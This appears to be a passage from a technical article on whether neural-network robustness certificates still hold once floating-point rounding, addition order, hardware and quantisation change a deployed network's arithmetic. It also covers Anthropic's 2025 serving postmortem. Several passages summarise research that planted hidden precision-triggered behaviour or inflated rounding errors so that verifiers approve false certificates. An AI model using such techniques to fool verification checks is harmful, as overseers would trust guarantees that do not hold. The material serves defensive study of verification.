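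An exemption would cover only the properties that these runs measured. Hundreds of clean refusal tests would not show whether a model had become sycophantic, so the operator would still need to have people try the new model and to keep a copy of the old one in case it had to be restored. The exemption would also save little time on refusal testing, since Cao and colleagues fine-tuned and tested a 30-billion-parameter model in about half an hour on one processor. Skipping expert testing would save more, because that testing is slow and expensive, but it was the only check that gave any sign of the problem with GPT-4o before release.

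## Does the certificate describe the network that actually runs?

A new chip or runtime can change a network's outputs even with the same weights, because chips round each result and may add the same numbers in different orders. Most verifiers ignore both effects, so their proofs apply to an idealised network that the deployed one only approximates.

### Why the order of addition matters

Networks usually compute in floating point, which stores a number as a fixed count of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 significant binary digits, double precision (float64) keeps 53 and half precision (float16) keeps 11. Above 2^24 (16,777,216), single precision can store only every second whole number at best. Adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision, while double precision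 gives the correct answer of 1.

The order of operations can affect a result as much as the number of digits kept. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with arithmetic that keeps one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Computing 4 − 5 first gives −1, and adding 7 then gives the correct answer, 6.

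A neuron may add thousands of products. Processors speed this up by splitting the sum into parts and combining the partial results. How they split it depends on the chip, the mathematical library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes together. There are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time, so a verifier can't try every way to add thousands.

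### Soundness on paper and in use

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier never approves a false property of the mathematical network. A practically sound one never approves a property that the deployed network can violate, whatever order of operations its environment uses. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for a plain sum.

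Many verifiers compute an interval for each value. After each addition, they round the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. It also contains the chip's result if the verifier uses the same precision and adds the numbers in the same order as the chip, but it may not if the order differs.

In single precision, computing 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right is exact at every step, so the verifier's interval runs from 4 to 4. A chip that starts with 2^24 rounds away each 1 it adds and ends with 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had also started with 2^24, its interval would have run from 0 to 8, which contains both 0 and 4.

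Running the verifier with more digits doesn't help, because the chip still rounds. Simple rules for choosing the order of addition don't work either. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest can miss the lowest result the chip may produce, and they suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. The problem is much easier when the chip always uses one known order, because the verifier can then use the same order.

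Szász and colleagues exploited this gap to get wrong results from every verifier they tested, using hidden behaviour that only certain numerical precisions or orders of operations activate.

### How often rounding overturns a certificate

Without an attacker, rounding can overturn a certificate only if there is almost no margin to spare. The two-weight network from the first section has a spare margin of 0.05. Rounding changes its margin by less than a millionth in single precision, whatever order the terms are added in, and by less than 0.005 in half precision, so its certificate holds in both. Larger networks accumulate more error, and some of their inputs have much less margin to spare.

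Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately searched for inputs on which the running network violates its certificate. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just certify it, then found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. They also compared several implementations of the same layer and found that their rounding errors followed different patterns, so a counterexample for one implementation may not work on another.

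Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how small the certified region has to be for this to happen. The study concerns a fast kind of certificate based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the margin can change as the input moves. If the input moves by a distance ε, the margin changes by at most L·ε. The certifier approves an input x if

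m(x) > L·ε

where m(x) is the margin at x. With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the certifier approves the input with 0.5 to spare. L is usually an overestimate, which adds some hidden safety.

Murray chose a certifier that has been formally proven correct and does its own calculations in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers in each number format.

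| Number format | Certified distance at which Murray found false certificates |
|---|---|
| Double precision | 10^−16 to 5×10^−15 |
| Single precision | 4×10^−8 to 2×10^−6 |
| Half precision | 4×10^−4 to 9×10^−3 |

The smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit image is one brightness level in one pixel, a distance of about 0.004. The single-precision distances are at least 2,000 times smaller, so no one could exploit those certificates with a real image. The half-precision distances reach more than twice that smallest change, though people normally certify these classifiers at 0.141 to 0.3.

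Murray also searched around every certified test image at those standard distances, in single precision, and found no false certificate. The search could have missed one, but false certificates are probably rare because rounding error would have to outweigh both the spare margin and the overestimate in L. A complete verifier doesn't overestimate in this way, so rounding is more likely to invalidate its certificates with the smallest margins.

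These results assume that whoever trained the network was honest. When Murray altered the digit classifier to enlarge its rounding errors about a millionfold, its accuracy hardly changed (98.33%, down from 98.40%), and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard distance, as were at least 370 (7.9%) of the certificates for a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier. An operator who certifies a network from an untrusted source therefore can't assume that rounding errors are negligible.

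### A certificate that allows for rounding

Choosing a larger L doesn't solve the problem. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant describes the running network. Murray keeps L for the mathematical network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding:

m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_x + E_near) > 0

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the running network computes at x. E_x bounds how far rounding moves that margin from its exact value, and E_near does the same for every input within distance ε. The check needs both because L applies only to exact margins. We use E_x to get from the computed margin at x to the exact one, L to get from there to the exact margin at the neighbouring input, and E_near to get to the computed margin at that input. In the example above, the input stays certified if E_x and E_near add up to less than 0.5.

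Murray's method calculates the allowances layer by layer. If D_k is the largest possible rounding error after layer k, then

D_k = α_k·D_(k−1) + β_k

where α_k is the most that the layer can amplify the error it receives and β_k is the error it adds. The added error grows with n·u, where n is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative error of one operation, 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−11 in half precision. The allowance is useful only if n·u is far below 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so n·u is about 0.0002 in single precision but 1.5 in half precision.

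The allowance for each sum holds for any order of addition. This addresses the difficulty that Szász and colleagues raised, at least on chips that follow the standard rounding rules. (Murray's computer-checked proof covers one order, and the extension to the others is a textbook result.)

The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the allowances.

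| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

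The loss is small except for CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the size of the input values, while L·ε grows with the certified distance. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the distance to be certified, compared with 35 times for the 62-class character network, so rounding takes up much more of the margin. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the character network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point.

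At half precision, the method certified nothing for any network. ERAN, a competing tool that also allows for rounding, certified nothing at half precision either, and its single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray's check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. So far the certifier handles only plain ReLU networks, and its theory doesn't cover operations that a chip fuses together or performs with special routines.

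### Differences between real chips

Schlögl and colleagues ran identical networks and inputs on 75 platforms with the same software version to measure how often hardware changes an output. They grouped platforms whose outputs matched exactly and found up to 26 groups. The 64 platforms that used ordinary processors formed between 3 and 16 groups, depending on the network. The other 11 used graphics processors and formed between 8 and 10 groups.

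On ordinary processors, each platform gave the same result every time. Results differed between platforms because of how many numbers the processor handles in one instruction and how many cores share the work. Graphics processors were less predictable because the software times several convolution algorithms before the first run and picks the fastest, so a momentary delay can change the choice. One graphics processor produced four different outputs in 33 runs with the same network and image.

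Labels rarely changed on natural inputs. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, a 2026 paper on medical image models, explains that a numerical difference changes the label only if it changes which class scores highest, so it is harmless when the leading class has a large margin. But an attacker can look for the exceptions. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) amplified these small differences until the label of a specially made input depended only on which mathematical library ran the network.

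Some differences between platforms have causes other than rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models across several makes of hardware. Outputs differed from the baseline for 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Ascend and 14.1% on Mac. The causes included an operation that appears to give wrong results in one of its modes, and different treatment of exceptional values. An allowance for rounding does not cover these faults, so an operator has to run the network on the new platform to look for them.

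### Why whole numbers help

Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the space the chip reserves for it. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested this on four Raspberry Pi boards, small computers that between them use three ARM processor designs.

All four boards gave identical single-precision outputs when they used the same backend (the part of the runtime that carries out the calculations). When the team switched backends on one board, the outputs changed for all 1,000 test images, but no labels changed. On average, the outputs from the two backends agreed in about 15 of the 23 binary digits that single precision stores after the leading 1. An 8-bit integer version of the network gave identical outputs on every board and with both backends.

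The result also held for two much larger image classifiers on two of the boards. These boards' processors use different instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, according to the software's documentation and the measured running times. All outputs were identical for 500 images per network, and all intermediate values matched on a subset of 50.

Each product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, and a 32-bit total can hold about two billion, so the chip can add roughly 131,000 products before the total might overflow. The widest layer of these networks has 2,048 channels, well below that limit.

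Some x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, are an exception. One of their instructions adds two products and stores the result in only 16 bits, so any sum above 32,767 becomes 32,767. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give the example 200×90 + 210×90, which should be 36,900. The final total then depends on which products the chip pairs. If the four products are 18,000, 18,900, −5,000 and −6,000, the total should be 25,900. Pairing the first two gives 32,767 − 11,000 = 21,767, while pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives the correct answer. Newer Intel instructions avoid this by adding directly into 32 bits.

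Converting the networks to 8-bit integers changed the label of 2.7% of images for the small network and 7% to 8% for the larger ones, so certificates for the original networks don't apply to the integer versions. To get a proof about the calculation the chips perform, an operator can certify the integer version directly, using a verifier that models integer arithmetic exactly. This verification is slow, but one proof can cover a fleet of compatible chips.

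In the ARM study, one version of the runtime accepted a request for a particular backend without reporting an error, then used the default backend. A build record therefore has to include both the backend the operator requested and the one that actually ran.

### Integer language models still differ

Integer arithmetic helps less with language models, because most 8-bit versions return to floating point after every layer. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) replaced only the kernel, or routine, that multiplies 8-bit matrices on a graphics processor. Every continuation differed between the two versions, including all 64 in the largest run. Yet each version of the smaller model reproduced its own text exactly after a restart.

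The integer totals were exact, so the difference had to arise later. Each kernel converts the total back to ordinary size by multiplying it by two scales, s_a for the inputs and s_w for the weights, and then rounds. Computing (total·s_a)·s_w can round differently from computing total·(s_a·s_w). Chen confirmed this explanation by changing the scales to powers of two, which make the multiplication exact under normal conditions, and the two versions then wrote identical text. Chen doesn't recommend this as a fix, since nobody has checked how it affects the model's quality. In the ARM tests, both backends apparently rescaled in the same way.

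No layer's output differed by more than the smallest step of its 16-bit format, but that was enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens was chosen. Chen fed both versions the same preceding text and compared 16,384 positions. Given one position where the chosen token changed and one where it didn't, the changed one had the smaller margin between its top two tokens about 94% of the time.

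Kaya's tests of quantised chat models showed that a change in wording is weak evidence of a change in safety. If swapping a single kernel changes the wording of every reply, an exact text comparison will fail after almost any port, whether or not the model has become less safe.

### Verifying the program itself

A verifier could avoid the gap between the mathematics and the running network by analysing the network's code. One obstacle, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation says only that a convolution "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related systems.

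Ordinary software verifiers do model floating-point arithmetic, so Manino, Farias and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 C programs in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The programs ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), should never fall as x rises. But one program that computes it in single precision returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never falling is therefore wrong for the code, though by a tiny amount.

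On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They can't yet replace network verifiers, even for small networks.

### Faults in serving Claude

Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three infrastructure faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since early August.

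The most widespread error was in routing, not arithmetic. The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. The second error was a misconfiguration of the TPU servers that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

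The third involved precision. Claude calculates the probability of each next token in a 16-bit format, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the program then got different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which occasionally gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

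Anthropic's tests before release didn't catch the problems. Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its test scores hardly moved. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and the third appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the likeliest tokens, developed tests that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

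The account concerns the quality of answers and doesn't report any effect on refusals. But it shows that a test on one platform, or at one batch size, can miss a fault that users encounter on another.

### What would settle which check a port needs

Comparing outputs is enough when the operator already has an argument that covers every input and only needs to confirm its assumptions. For an integer network, the argument has to show that totals never overflow or get cut off, and that both builds rescale in the same way. For a floating-point network, the argument can be a certificate like Murray's, as long as the new platform follows the standard rounding rules at the same precision.

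The comparison should allow for a tolerance, because floating-point hardware can't be expected to produce identical outputs. Yao, Su and colleagues designed such a check in *TAO* (2026) for customers who want to know whether a cloud provider ran the agreed model. They measured how much each operation's result normally varies across four kinds of graphics processor. For transformers, the usual differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. A port whose errors far exceed the usual range probably contains a bug, even if they are within the theoretical limit.

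A port needs a new proof if it lowers the precision or if the spare margin in the old certificates is unknown or very small. Such a proof may not be available yet for half precision. Many accelerators multiply in half precision but add in single precision, which reduces the error, and Murray suggests modelling this next. If that produces useful certificates, operators could keep using proofs on hardware where they now have to rely on tests.

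Language models need a new safety test on each platform, at the batch sizes that users get.

For certified classifiers, the most useful missing evidence is a direct count of failures. Researchers could take the certified inputs with the smallest spare margins, search for counterexamples around them at the usual distances on several dozen platforms, and record how many certificates fail and why. If nearly all the failures came from bugs, operators would gain more from testing each platform's routines than from proving every property again. If rounding alone caused a noticeable share, even at single precision, a certificate that ignores rounding would not be enough when moving a network to any other platform.
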